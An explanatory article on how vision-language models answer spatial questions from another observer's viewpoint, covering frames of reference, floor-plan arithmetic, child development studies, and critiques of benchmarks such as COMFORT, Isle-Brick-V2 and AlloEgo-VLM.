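# Perspective-taking in vision-language models: answering questions from another observer's position in a scene

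## What it means to answer from another observer's position

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes pictures and text as input and answers in text. Someone might give it a photograph of a living room and ask, "What is on my right if I sit on the sofa?" The model receives the photograph, which a camera took from one spot in the room, together with the words of the question, and it returns a few words such as "the lamp". Reading the answer straight off the photograph can go wrong. If the sofa faces the camera, the things to the right of it in the picture are on the sitter's left. Perspective-taking, for these models, is the ability to answer from a position other than the camera's. (In psychology the word also covers grasping what another person feels or believes, which is a different matter.)

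Robots and driving systems need perspective-taking because they share space with people who see the scene from other positions. *Beyond Recognition* (Góral, Ziarko and colleagues, 2025) mentions an autonomous car that has to anticipate what a nearby driver can see, and an industrial robot that should check whether a coworker can see an object before handing it over.

### Viewpoints and frames of reference

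Words like "left" and "behind" have no meaning without a frame of reference, which is an origin and a set of directions for describing places. In *The use of embodied self-rotation for visual and spatial perspective-taking*, Surtees, Apperly and Samson (2013) use examples from Brussels to illustrate three kinds of frame. An absolute frame takes its directions from something fixed in the environment, so Birmingham is north of Brussels wherever the viewer is. A relative frame takes them from the viewer, so one building may be "in front of" another only for someone looking from a particular square. An intrinsic frame takes them from one of the things being described. For example, a palace behind a woman is in front of her once she turns around.

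A question about a photograph is most obviously answered from the camera viewpoint, the position and direction from which the camera took the picture. Some questions must instead be answered from the position of a person, object or imagined sitter, called the reference observer. The reference observer needs a place and a front, but not eyes. Surtees and colleagues point out that a book can lie to the front and left of a chair just as it can with a person, and that a person who shuts her eyes loses her visual perspective but still has a left and a right. A round stool has a place but no front, so nothing lies to its right from the stool's own position.

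When the reference observer is a person or object visible in the picture, the viewpoint is entity-centred. *Perspective-Aware Reasoning in Vision-Language Models via Mental Imagery Simulation* (Lee, Je and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical question: if you stand at the man's position, facing where he is facing, is the dog on the left or the right of him? An imagined viewpoint is one that nobody in the picture occupies, such as "in the doorway, facing the window". *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning* (2026) describes it as "unobserved and specified in natural language". The description has to state which way the observer faces, because there is no visible body to show it. The sofa question is a borderline case. Nobody is on the sofa, but the sofa is in the picture and its front determines which way a sitter would face, so in practice the question works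 like an entity-centred one.

For decades, people have taken tests that ask them to imagine a scene from another viewpoint. Each page of the *Perspective Taking/Spatial Orientation Test* (Hegarty, Kozhevnikov and Waller, 2022) shows a drawing of scattered objects. A test taker might imagine standing at the flower and facing the tree, then draw an arrow in a circle to show the direction of the cat. Test takers have five minutes for 12 items and may not mark the drawing or turn the booklet, presumably because turning the page would let them do physically what they are supposed to do mentally.

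The word "allocentric" causes confusion in this field because psychologists and most papers on vision-language models use it differently. In psychology, "egocentric" describes places from an observer's own position and "allocentric" describes them independently of any observer, as a map does. Most papers on vision-language models use "allocentric" for the view from another entity. Lee and colleagues define allocentric reasoning as answering from perspectives other than the camera's, and *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) uses the term for a frame centred on the target that the question names. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026) use both meanings in *AlloEgo-VLM*. They define the allocentric perspective as independent of the observer, but apply it to a sofa that faces the camera, with a plant on the camera's left and the sofa's right. To a psychologist, the sofa's right is an egocentric direction,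 with the sofa as the ego, while "north of the sofa" would be allocentric.

This is more than a quibble about labels. A model could hold a perfectly good map of the room, which is allocentric knowledge in the psychologist's sense, and still fail the sofa question, because it would have to convert the map into the sitter's left and right. "Entity-centred" avoids the clash. (Whether a bare phrase like "right of the sofa" means the camera's right or the sofa's is a separate question about language, which the wording "my right if I sit on the sofa" sidesteps.)

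### The change of viewpoint on a floor plan

The viewpoint transformation converts the positions of objects from the camera's frame to the reference observer's frame. This takes only a little arithmetic in a top-down view that ignores height.

Let the observer be at the point o and face along f, an arrow of length 1. The observer's right-hand direction is then r = (f_y, −f_x), which is f after a quarter-turn clockwise. For a thing at the point p:

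- distance ahead of the observer = (p − o)·f
- distance to the observer's right = (p − o)·r

The dot means the product of the two first coordinates plus the product of the two second coordinates. A negative distance ahead means the thing is behind the observer, and a negative distance to the right means it is on the observer's left.

In this example, the camera is at (0,0) and looks along +y, with distances in metres. Its forward vector f is (0,1) and its right vector r is (1,0). A sofa is at (0,4) and a lamp is at (2,3). From the camera's position, the lamp is 3 m ahead and 2 m to the right, while the sofa is 4 m directly ahead, so the lamp appears to the right of the sofa in the photograph.

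An observer sitting on the sofa faces the camera, so o = (0,4), f = (0,−1) and r = (−1,0). Subtracting o from the lamp's position gives (2,−1). The distance ahead is 2·0 + (−1)·(−1) = 1, and the distance to the right is 2·(−1) + (−1)·0 = −2. The lamp is therefore 1 m ahead of the observer and 2 m to the observer's left.

If the sofa is turned on the spot to face +x, toward the right-hand side of the photograph, then f = (1,0) and r = (0,−1), and the same lamp is 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. The correct answer changes because the sofa's heading has changed, even though the camera, the lamp and the sofa's position have not. The table adds the two remaining quarter-turns.

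| Sofa faces | f | r | Lamp, for the sitter | Same side as in the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the camera (−y) | (0,−1) | (−1,0) | 1 m ahead, 2 m left | no |
| picture right (+x) | (1,0) | (0,−1) | 2 m ahead, 1 m right | yes |
| away from the camera (+y) | (0,1) | (1,0) | 1 m behind, 2 m right | yes |
| picture left (−x) | (−1,0) | (0,1) | 2 m behind, 1 m left | no |

A model that ignores the sitter and takes "right" to mean the right side of the picture still gets the second and third rows correct. Items on which both viewpoints give the same answer therefore cannot detect perspective-taking, however many of them a test contains. A model without the ability would get full marks on a test built only from sofas that face away from the camera. Detecting perspective-taking requires items on which the two viewpoints give different answers. On these, a model can make an egocentric error,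 which is an answer that is right from the camera viewpoint but wrong from the reference observer's.

The same method works for the other cases. For the person at the flower who faces the tree, o is the flower's position and f is the vector from the flower to the tree, scaled to length 1. In three dimensions, one also needs an up direction. Lee and colleagues, who carry out the transformation by computer, place the reference observer at the origin and align its facing direction with one of the axes. The arithmetic is trivial for a machine once it has o, f and p, but a photograph gives none of them directly. Because the photograph is flat, the machine has to estimate depth to get the distances, and it has to infer the heading from how the sofa or the person looks.

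### Perspective-taking in people

Researchers' tests of models derive from experiments on children. In *The Child's Conception of Space*, Jean Piaget and Bärbel Inhelder showed children a model of three mountains and asked how an observer in another position would see it. *Picturing perspectives* (Frick, Möhring and Newcombe, 2014) recounts that children up to the age of nine or ten made many mistakes and often picked their own view instead of the observer's. Piaget and Inhelder concluded that young children cannot coordinate several perspectives. Their finding prompted hundreds of studies, in many of which researchers tried to show that younger children could succeed.

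Much of the disagreement about the age at which children can take another's perspective went away once John Flavell and his colleagues split the ability in two. Level-1 perspective-taking is judging whether another observer can see an object, and Level-2 is judging how the object looks to that observer or which side it is on from their position. Surtees and colleagues describe a classic task for each level. In the Level-1 task, a child sees a cat on one side of an upright card while an adult sitting opposite sees a dog on the other, and three-year-olds can report that the adult sees a dog. In the Level-2 task, a picture of a turtle lies flat on the table, right way up for the child, and three-year-olds cannot report that it looks upside down to the adult.

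Surtees and colleagues distinguish visual perspective-taking, which concerns how a thing looks to another observer, from spatial perspective-taking, which concerns where it lies relative to that observer. Research on models usually calls both Level-2. Góral and colleagues, for instance, test Level-1 by asking whether a toy figure can see an object, and Level-2 by asking whether the object is in front of the figure, behind it, or to its left or right.

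Children develop Level-1 perspective-taking early. In *Level I perspective-taking at 24 months of age*, Moll and Tomasello (2006) had an adult enter a room and search for something. The child could see two objects, but a barrier hid one of them from the adult. Children aged 24 months handed over the object the adult could not see, while those aged 18 months did not. Other studies have found signs of Level-1 perspective-taking in infancy.

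Children usually manage Level-2 perspective-taking at four to five, and improve markedly between six and eight. Moll and Meltzoff (2011), in *How does it look?*, found an earlier ability: children of 36 months could tell how an object looked to an adult who saw it through a colour filter. Frick and colleagues doubt that this is a Level-2 task, because a child can follow the adult's line of sight, notice that it passes through the filter, and name the filter's colour. Their objection seems good, since nothing in the filter task has to swap sides. A later filter experiment, which Ding, Chen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *What factors influence level-2 visual perspective-taking ability in 4-year-old children?*, also suggests that the early ability is limited. Three-year-olds were right on 71% of trials when they only had to choose by the adult's view, but on 44% when they had to compare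 the adult's view with their own. At four and a half, the figures were 79% and 74%.

Adults manage both levels, but their response times suggest that they use a different method for each. Pascale Michelon and Jeffrey Zacks showed adults photographs of a doll at a table of objects and asked either whether the doll could see a given object or whether the object was on the doll's left. Response times for the visibility question grew with the distance between the doll and the object but not with the angle between the doll's heading and the participant's, as one would expect if people trace a line of sight from the doll to the object. Response times for the left-right question did grow with the angle, as though participants imagined moving into the doll's place and judged the side from there. This difference is less surprising given the floor plan, where deciding whether a barrier blocks the view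 requires only o, p and whatever stands between them, not the direction r.

Surtees and colleagues tested the idea of imagined self-movement by turning participants' bodies. Forty students sat in a rotating chair with their chins on a rest, so that their view of the screen stayed the same whichever way their bodies pointed. The pictures showed a figure whose heading differed from theirs by 0, 60, 120 or 180 degrees. One group judged whether a cube was to the figure's left or right, and the other judged which numeral the figure would read on top of it. Response times rose with the angle in both groups. The effect of body posture was only a trend in this experiment, but it was clear in a second one with 32 students and angles of 120 and 150 degrees. People answered faster when their own bodies had turned the same way as the figure, and the benefit was larger for left and right than for numerals.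 Since the view of the screen was constant, this result is hard to explain unless people used their own bodies in some way to make the judgments.

In earlier work, the same group found that angle had no effect on judgements of "in front of" and "behind", which behaved like visibility judgements. A test that asks mostly about front and back may therefore miss whatever makes left and right hard for people. For left and right, response time rises most steeply once the difference in heading passes 60 to 90 degrees, according to *The influence of another's actions and presence on perspective taking*. This may be partly because, below 90 degrees, the other person's right still points roughly the same way as one's own.

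Mental rotation, or working out how an object would look after a turn, resembles perspective-taking but involves no other observer. *Why axis inversion?*, a paper on controls for 3D displays, describes the best-known experiment, in which Shepard and Metzler asked people whether two drawings showed the same solid shape. The time people took to answer rose linearly with the angle between the two shapes. The two skills are mathematically equivalent, because turning the whole room around the observer gives the same distances ahead and to the right as turning the observer the opposite way.

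People do not treat imagining themselves in another position as the same as imagining the scene rotating, though. Frick and colleagues cite experiments by Huttenlocher and Presson in which children of eight or nine coped well with questions like "if you sat over there, what would be closest to you?" but found such questions harder when they had to imagine the array turning instead. Hegarty and Waller (2004), in *A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities*, found that adults' scores on the two kinds of test were separable, whatever the method of testing, but "quite highly correlated". Negen (2025), in *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, compared how performance changes with angle. The profile was a straight line for mental rotation but had a notch for perspective-taking, and a second experiment confirmed that the profiles differ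 in shape and not just in the size of the effect. The two processes seem to be distinct but have a good deal in common, so a score on a mental-rotation test is weak evidence about perspective-taking, at least in people.

### Chance level, and scores below it

Chance level is the score expected from guessing at random among the allowed answers. It is 50% for a choice between left and right, and 25% for a choice among four pictures. When a test mixes formats, its chance level combines theirs. Góral and colleagues, for example, put chance at 41.1% for a visibility question and a location question taken together. Readers need the chance level to interpret a raw percentage, though it is not always enough.

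Frick and colleagues showed 80 four- to eight-year-olds pictures of a toy photographer aiming a camera at one, two or four objects, and asked which of four photographs the toy had taken. The four-year-olds got 35% right and the eight-year-olds 76%, where guessing would give 25%. The four-year-olds' score is weak evidence of perspective-taking, because on 6 of the 18 trials the photographer looked from the same direction as the child. A child who always chose her own view would therefore have scored 33%. On the trials that required a change of viewpoint, the four-year-olds' accuracy ranged from 9% to 31%, depending on the angle and the number of objects.

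Frick and colleagues also found a pattern in children's wrong answers. Children chose their own view more often at age five than at four, then less often as they got older. The researchers suspect that many four-year-olds were guessing, whereas five-year-olds had begun to prefer their own view systematically, which is a kind of development even though their answers were no better.

Ding and colleagues gave a similar task to 163 four-year-olds, and their figures for pairs of geometric solids separate the two behaviours neatly. With the photographer at 90 degrees to the child, 27% of answers were correct and about a third of the errors showed the child's own view, which is just what random choice among three wrong pictures would produce. With the photographer directly opposite, 35% were correct and about three-quarters of the errors showed the child's own view. The two accuracies are not far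 apart, but one looks like guessing and the other looks like egocentrism. (That 90 degrees was harder than 180 does not fit the steady rise with angle in adults. Ding and colleagues offer possible reasons but measured only the children's choices, not how they reached them.)

A score well below chance is more informative than a score at chance, because guessing rarely produces it. Over 100 four-option questions, a guesser averages 25 correct with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so a score of 10 is about three and a half standard deviations below the average, too low to attribute to bad luck. A model that scores 10 is using information from the picture in a way that consistently leads to wrong answers. Answering from the camera viewpoint has this effect when the test consists of conflicting items. If every sofa faces the camera and the choice is between left and right, a model that always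 answers from the camera viewpoint scores 0%, and reversing each of its answers would give 100%.

Across the four headings in the table, however, the same model is right twice, the same score expected from guessing. The total score therefore needs a breakdown of the errors, as in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), where most of the 103 models tested scored below chance and roughly three-quarters of the errors reproduced the camera's view.

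## Whose left and right a question means

The question "What is on my right if I sit on the sofa?" has one correct answer because it specifies an observer. "Is the ball to the left of the car?" doesn't specify one, so "left" could mean the camera's left, the car's own left, or the left of anyone standing nearby, and these may differ. An answer from the camera viewpoint is an egocentric error only if the question fixes another frame of reference. Otherwise, it is one of several correct answers, and in English it is usually the expected one.

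### One scene, five readings

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe the competing readings of left and right in *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, drawing on the work of the linguist Stephen Levinson. On the floor plan used earlier, let the camera be at (0,0) and look along +y. A car at (0,4) faces the left-hand side of the photograph. A ball at (−2,5) appears 2 m to the left of the car and 1 m farther away. A woman at (−5,4) looks at the car from the left of the photograph.

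In the car's own frame, the ball is 2 m ahead and 1 m to the right. A viewer's frame is more complicated because the viewer has to assign the car a front and a left, and languages do this differently. English speakers usually treat the near side of an object as its front but keep their own left and right, as in a mirror. Hausa speakers tend to apply their own directions to the object unchanged, which makes the far side the front. Tamil speakers tend to rotate the directions by 180 degrees, as if the car faced the viewer, which also swaps left and right.

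| Reading | Where the ball is | "The ball is left of the car" |
|---|---|---|
| Camera's, English convention (reflected) | 2 m left, 1 m behind | true |
| Camera's, Hausa convention (translated) | 2 m left, 1 m in front | true |
| Camera's, Tamil convention (rotated) | 2 m right, 1 m behind | false |
| Car's own | 1 m right, 2 m in front | false |
| Woman's, English convention | 1 m left, 2 m in front | true |

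Some phrases are less ambiguous. "Her left hand" means the hand on her own left wherever the camera is, while "to the left of her" usually means the left of the picture. Test writers can also specify the viewpoint by describing a situation. In *OmniSpatial* (2025), a collection of spatial questions for models, one example is "If you are entering the classroom, on which side are the students?"

### COMFORT and the readings that models adopt

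Lee, Zhang and colleagues built a test called COMFORT to find out how models interpret ambiguous spatial questions. They rendered 3D scenes in which one object circles another in steps of 10 degrees, giving 36 pictures per circuit. In the first part of the test, both objects are balls, which have no front, so the possible readings are the reflected, translated and rotated conventions. In the second part, a basketball circles one of ten objects with a clear front, such as a car, a horse or a sofa, while a woman looks on. The woman always faces right in the picture and the central object faces left or right, so their directions differ from the camera's. The English version has 720 test cases in the first part and 57,600 in the second.

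Every question has the form "Is the ball to the left of the car?" Models lean towards yes, so counting the yeses would not reveal much. The researchers instead took the probability of "yes" as a share of the combined probability of "yes" and "no", rescaled it to run from 0 to 1, and traced how it changed as the ball moved around the car. They compared this curve with an ideal one for each convention, (cos θ + 1)/2, where θ is the angle between the ball's actual direction and the direction the word means under that convention. The ideal value is 1 when the ball is exactly to the left, one half when it is at right angles to that, and 0 when it is exactly to the right. The researchers treated the convention with the smallest root-mean-square gap between the two curves as the one the model uses.

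The nine models, now dated, include two sizes each of InstructBLIP and LLaVA-1.5, as well as InternLM-XComposer2 and OpenAI's GPT-4o from May 2024. Six of the nine gave answers that best fitted the English mirror, or reflected, convention for the balls and the camera's frame for objects with a front. For the balls, the gap between GPT-4o's answers and the reflected convention was 27 points out of 100, compared with 50 for the translated convention and 56 for the rotated. Random answers gave a gap of about 46. The other three models, all from the BLIP family, showed no clear preference and often reported objects that were not there. The preference for the camera's frame was much stronger for left and right than for front and back. For "behind", GPT-4o's answers fitted the object's own frame about as well as the camera's.

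This behaviour is reasonable, since English speakers do the same. But the models also did poorly when the question named a viewpoint other than the camera's, as in "From the car's viewpoint, is the ball to the left of the car?" Averaged over the four directions, GPT-4o was right on 78% of questions from the camera's viewpoint, 53% from the object's and 49% from the woman's. The other models also scored close to 50% on the last two. Naming the camera's viewpoint did not help either. InternLM-XComposer2 already tended to use that viewpoint, but its score fell by 7 points, to 85.6%, when the question specified it.

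As with the sofa's four headings, a model can score near 50% without guessing. The central object is side-on to the camera, so the two frames give the same yes-or-no answer for half of the ball's positions. A model that always answered from the camera's viewpoint would therefore score about 50%.

COMFORT also measures whether a model gives consistent answers. A ball 30 degrees to one side of the front should be as much "in front" as a ball 30 degrees to the other side, and the probabilities of "left" and "right" for the same picture should add up to 1. On this second check and the equivalent one for "front" and "back", GPT-4o was typically off by 14 to 17 points, compared with 44 for random answers. Lee, Zhang and colleagues describe this as not significantly better than random, which is hard to reconcile with their own figures. The smoothness results support their claim better. Moving the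 ball by 10 degrees should change the answer only a little, but GPT-4o's curves were more jagged than random ones.

Finally, the team asked GPT-4o the questions without a named viewpoint in 109 languages. In nearly all of them, its answers favored the viewer's frame, and in Tamil and Hausa they followed the English mirror convention rather than the one speakers of those languages prefer. The team machine-translated the questions and checked them by translating them back, but a Tamil speaker might have phrased them differently. Even so, a Hausa speaker who asked this model what was in front of the car would probably have got an answer about the wrong side.

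### Do captions explain the preference?

Lee, Zhang and colleagues suspect that models default to the camera's left and right because they are trained on captions from the web. People who describe a picture on a screen naturally use their own left and right, so their captions would rarely use any other frame of reference. This explanation is plausible, but their experiments do not test it.

Captions may not use "left" and "right" often enough to teach a model anything about them. Kamath, Hessel and Chang (2023) found in *What's "up" with vision-language models?* that LAION-2B, a popular collection of web pictures with captions, holds little reliable data for learning spatial relations. Giving more weight to examples with prepositions did not solve the problem. The default might instead come from later training on questions and answers, which may have been generated from positions in the image.

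A first step would be to sample captions that contain "left" or "right", keep those where the viewer's side and the object's side differ, and count how often the writer meant each. A stronger test would be to train otherwise identical models on captions with different proportions of object-centred descriptions and see whether the models' default interpretation of "left" and "right" changes with the proportion.

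Body parts offer a further check, because "her left hand" conventionally means the hand on her own left. If models learn from captions whose left and right each phrase uses, they should handle such phrases well. *Human-Centric Image Captioning with Subject-Centered Spatial Understanding* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of description on 2,981 pictures of people, with reference captions that annotators had corrected to use the subject's own left and right. Current models described appearance and coarse actions well but consistently struggled to tell left body parts from right ones. Either the models apply the viewer's left and right to phrases that call for the subject's, or web captions mix up hands too. Telling which would require counting how often web captions do this.

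### Equivalent questions, different answers

A model can also make errors with "left" and "right" even within a single frame of reference. "The turtle is to the left of the fox" and "the fox is to the right of the turtle" describe the same fact in any one frame, so a model that interprets them correctly should accept both or neither.

Khemlani, Tran and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision language models are unreliable at trivial spatial cognition* with TableTest, a set of 4,032 rendered pictures of two objects side by side on a table. They asked three models, now old, about the same pictures in eight ways. Llama 3.2 was right 98% of the time when the question was "Is the blender to the left of or to the right of the cupcake?", but 74% of the time when it had to complete "The blender is to the [blank] of the cupcake". When it had to pick a false statement from four, two of which were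 false, it was right 44% of the time, which is below chance.

Smaller changes also affected accuracy. For the object on the left, the three models together got 89% right when the question offered "left" before "right" and 66% when it offered "right" first. InstructBLIP completed the fill-in sentence correctly 92% of the time when the left-hand object came first and 12% when it came second. A model that wrote "left" almost regardless of the picture would produce similar results.

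Newer open models still have some of this trouble. Zhang (2026), in *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong*, had models write a short chain of reasoning before answering yes-or-no and other two-way questions about depth and position. After writing a true relation, open models answered wrongly on 2.4% of questions that restated it, but on 29.5% of questions that reversed it. The six leading closed models in the study, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, lost no accuracy by writing out their reasoning, so they presumably handle such reversals better.

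The wording of a question can make it hard to tell from a model's answers which frame of reference it is using. COMFORT uses one sentence pattern per viewpoint, so a model that has trouble with the pattern may appear unable to adopt the viewpoint. A perspective-taking test is safer if each question is asked both ways round and counted as correct only when the two answers agree.

### AlloEgo-VLM: giving both readings

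Chen and colleagues trained AlloEgo-VLM, published in August 2026, to handle this ambiguity by answering in both frames. Asked "Where is the plant?", it names a reference object, states which way that object faces, and describes where the plant is, first in the picture and then from that object's viewpoint. If the reference object has no front, as with a bucket, it gives only the picture description. A small classifier sends spatial questions to the added component that produces these answers, and other questions to the unmodified model.

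The dataset has about 4,000 training examples and 1,000 test examples, each with a picture, a question that doesn't specify a frame of reference, and an answer in the double format. For the first 500 examples, GPT-4o drafted the answers, image-analysis programs corrected the positions and added depth order, and people fixed the remaining errors, mostly in headings and object-centred sides. The researchers then fine-tuned a model on these examples, used it to write answers for new pictures, had people check them, and trained again on the larger set. They repeated this process five times, with little gain after the third.

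On the ambiguous questions, untrained models did not state a frame of reference in 95% to 100% of their answers. Chen and colleagues also report how often the remaining answers were correct, but there were too few of them for those figures to mean much. The percentages are consistent with a set of 405 questions, which would make GPT-4o's 67% two correct answers out of three and Gemma 3's 100% a single correct answer.

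In the main comparison, GPT-4o graded each answer from 1 to 10 for similarity to the reference answer. These are the average grades for the object-centred description:

| Model | Told only the format | Given detailed instructions | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 2.65 | 4.16 | 6.25 |
| Llama 3.2 (11B) | 3.74 | 3.38 | 6.72 |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 3.94 | 3.86 | 4.30 |
| GPT-4o | 5.05 | 5.91 | – |

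Fine-tuning clearly helped two of the three models, while instructions alone slightly lowered the grades of Llama and Gemma. The object-centred half of the answer remained weaker even after training. The fine-tuned Qwen model scored 8.19 on the picture description.

One reason to discount the grades is that GPT-4o both drafted answers and marked them. The grades also measure similarity rather than accuracy. The prompt for the drafts contains a sample answer that gets the side wrong. It describes a dog facing the observer, with a cat to the right of the dog in the picture, and says the cat is on the dog's right. The comparison models date from May 2024 to March 2025, so the results don't show how the leading models of August 2026 would compare.

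A more concrete test used a simulated robot, with ten trials in each of six scenes. When told to find an object to the right of a sofa that faced it, the robot succeeded every time with AlloEgo-VLM and never with the plain Qwen model. When the sofa was replaced by a wheelchair facing away, so that the wheelchair's right was also the camera's right, the robot succeeded every time with the plain model and only half the time with AlloEgo-VLM. The scoring is also odd for a project about ambiguity, because the instruction named no frame, yet for objects with a front only the object's own right counted as correct.

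### Inferring the frame, stating it or asking

Chen and colleagues argue that users should not have to specify a frame, because people rarely do so in conversation. A model could infer the likely frame from context, as listeners do, but the conventions differ. English speakers use the viewer's left and right by default, but Xie, Lv and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report of RoboSpatial Challenge at CVPR 2026*, point out that people may use a chair's own left and right, because the way a person sits in it gives it a front. People who instruct a robot often prefer the robot's viewpoint to their own, according to work that Lee, Zhang and colleagues cite. A model that guesses the frame without saying so can therefore easily be wrong, and an answer like "on the left" doesn't show the user which frame it chose.

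A model can state the frame in a few extra words, as in "on the left in the picture, which is the sofa's right". Asking the user which frame they mean takes an extra turn, which is wasted when both frames give the same side. *AmbiSteer* (2026) includes a plain instruction for each approach, one to ask a clarifying question and one to list every possible referent, though the second concerns which object a phrase refers to, not whose left it means. On balance, a model does best to follow a clear cue if there is one, and otherwise to state the frame whenever the readings differ. But the model must also get the object's side right, because naming the frame correctly and giving the wrong side is worse than not naming the frame at all.

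Xie and colleagues encountered this problem with RoboBrain2.5, a model for robots, when they asked it to mark free space "to the right of the chair". The model defaulted to the camera's right, and explaining how to convert between the chair's frame and the camera's did not reliably fix this. They therefore had the model judge which way the chair faced, used a lookup table to rewrite the question in camera terms, asked again, and merged the new answer with the first. This raised success by 1.7 to 3.3 percentage points, depending on the prompt. Merging works when the answer is a set of points, which can cover both sides of the chair. A robot that has to put down a cup can use only one side, so it is worth the delay to ask the user which side they mean.

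## What another observer sees and where things lie for that observer

To compare Level-1 perspective-taking (can the man see the cup?) fairly with Level-2 (is the cup on his left?), a test must ask both kinds of question about the same pictures. Otherwise, one score may be lower only because its pictures are harder to make out. Góral and colleagues did this with a set of photographs called Isle-Brick-V2.

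### Seven questions about a LEGO figure

The set has 144 photographs, each showing a LEGO figure and one object, such as a cat or a wardrobe, on a white surface. For each of nine pairs of figure and object, the researchers put the object on each of four sides of the figure, with the figure facing both toward it and away from it, and photographed each arrangement from table height and from above (9 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 144). They staged the scenes themselves so that no model could have seen the pictures in training.

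Models answered seven questions about each photograph, one at a time and in their own words, with a limit of 128 tokens (roughly a hundred words). The prompt for the last question suggested the terms front, left, right and back.

Some pictures have two correct answers. If the top of the picture is north, for instance, a figure facing the bottom right corner faces both south and east. Góral and colleagues scored each answer by precision, the share of its directions that are correct. "Northeast" gets half a point if the correct answer is "north". "Front" gets a full point if "front" and "right" are both correct, so an answer loses points for including a wrong direction but not for leaving out a correct one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet risked this penalty most often, giving two directions in 68 of its 144 answers to the last question.

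| Question | Best fixed answer | GPT-4o | Other eight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many objects besides the figure? | "one": 100% | 100% | 34.0–100% |
| How many figures? | "one": 100% | 100% | 94.4–100% |
| Are both on the same surface? | "yes": 100% | 100% | 82.6–100% |
| In which compass direction from the figure is the object? | "north": 35% | 98.6% | 79.9–97.2% |
| Which compass direction does the figure face? | "south": 42% | 72.9% | 29.9–64.6% |
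| Does the figure see the object? | "yes" or "no": 50% | 87.5% | 38.9–59.0% |
| Where is the object from the figure's perspective? | "front" or "back": 50% | 59.0% | 20.1–39.6% |

The second column, derived from the published answer key, shows the score a model would get by giving the same answer for every picture.

Nearly all the models handled the first four questions well. The main exception was Qwen3-2B, the smallest, which sometimes counted the white background as an object. Scores fell on the remaining three questions, where the figure's heading mattered. GPT-4o was the best of the nine models on all three, and the only one clearly better than chance on visibility. The models are old by now, with five dating from 2024 and four from 2025.

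### What the answer key lets through

Every picture contains one figure and one object on the same surface, so a model could answer the first three questions correctly without using the picture. This makes the contrast between recognising a scene and taking a perspective less clear than it appears.

The last question has a more serious problem, which is that a model could score 50% by always answering "front". The figure always faces toward the object or away from it, so the answer key includes "front" for exactly half the pictures and "back" for the other half. "Left" and "right" appear only as second correct answers. GPT-4o's 95% confidence interval starts at 51%, and every other model scored below 50%.

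The models did not have this information, so their wrong answers are real mistakes. But the answer key changes what the question measures. The object is in front of the figure exactly when the figure can see it, so the last two questions test the same fact. People also judge front and back much as they judge visibility. Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, accordingly class the Góral team's work as a test of Level-1 perspective-taking only.

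GPT-4o's 28-point drop between the last two questions is therefore weak evidence of a gap between the levels. It looks more like the trouble with equivalent wordings described earlier. The models often said that an object behind the figure was to its left or right. They would make such errors if they answered according to the object's side of the picture, since half the objects stand to the left or right of the figure as the camera sees it. A model that did this consistently would score about 25%, getting almost none of those pictures right and half of the rest. Góral and colleagues sort the errors by correct answer and not by the object's place in the picture, so their breakdown doesn't show whether this is the cause.

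The key also flatters some scores on the figure's heading. Always answering "south" would beat four of the nine models.

Claude 3 Sonnet scored low on visibility for a different reason. In 39 of 144 cases it objected that a toy cannot really see, although the question told models to assume that the figure could. If all 39 were marked wrong, the model was right on about 53% of the other cases, which is still no better than guessing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mostly did not object, and scored 56.2%.

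### A hint about the heading, and a model that kept answering "east"

Góral and colleagues found that telling the models which way the figure faces barely raised their scores on whether the figure sees the object. One way to answer that question is to find the figure's heading and the object's location, then check that the two directions match. The models located the object well but judged the heading poorly, so the heading had seemed to be what limited their scores.

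This result is surprising because the hint reduces the problem to comparing two compass directions. The models could usually name one, and the other was in the prompt. Either they could not combine the two facts, or they did not approach the question this way. The second seems at least as likely, since the prompt contained no instruction to work through the steps.

GPT-4-Turbo's answers about the heading were odd in themselves, as it nearly always chose "east". The researchers tried to find out why with a subset of 36 pictures:

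- Without the object in the picture, GPT-4-Turbo still answered "east" 31 times.
- Zooming in by 10%, 30% or 50% left its score between 42% and 47%.
- With N, E, S and W marked on the picture, it answered "east" 27 times and scored 34%.

They also showed it eight photographs of a real person facing various ways, and it answered "east" for all eight.

Góral and colleagues suspect that the model relies on a language habit instead of the picture. Their experiments make clutter, small figures and plastic faces unlikely causes, at least for this model. But models trained on similar text should share a habit learned from ordinary text, and the other models most often gave different answers. Claude 3 Sonnet almost always answered "west", and Llama 3.2 leaned toward "south".

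### Left and right at every angle

Prunty and colleagues tested the levels separately. Their pictures show a room from above, with a person in the middle and a number or letter on the floor. The person's heading differs from the viewer's by 0 to 180 degrees. In one set of 3,000 pictures, the symbol is in front of or behind the person, and the question is whether the person can see it. In another set, the symbol is always visible to the person but slightly to one side, and the question is which side. Chance level is 50% for both questions. In pilot runs, models had trouble identifying which way the person was facing, so the researchers drew an arrow along the person's line of sight.

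| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, visible? | 70% | 67% | 74% | 78% |
| GPT-4o, left or right? | 78% | 59% | 44% | 19% |
| o4-mini, visible? | 99% | 81% | 83% | 98% |
| o4-mini, left or right? | 86% | 66% | 63% | 80% |
| o3, visible? | 77% | 79% | 77% | 75% |
| o3, left or right? | 61% | 56% | 50% | 66% |

As with humans, the angle had little effect on GPT-4o's judgments of visibility but a large effect on its judgments of left and right. Adults get slower as the angle grows but stay accurate, whereas GPT-4o's accuracy on left and right dropped sharply. Its score of 19%, on a two-way choice where guessing would average 50%, suggests that it often answered from its own viewpoint instead of the other observer's.

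The other two models, o4-mini and o3, are OpenAI systems that reason at length before they answer. They did worse at intermediate angles but recovered when the person faced the viewer. Prunty and colleagues think the models used a shortcut, swapping left and right whenever the person faced the viewer, which works at 180 degrees but doesn't help when the person stands side-on. This explanation fits the pattern, though o3's scores are hard to interpret because it often gave invalid answers.

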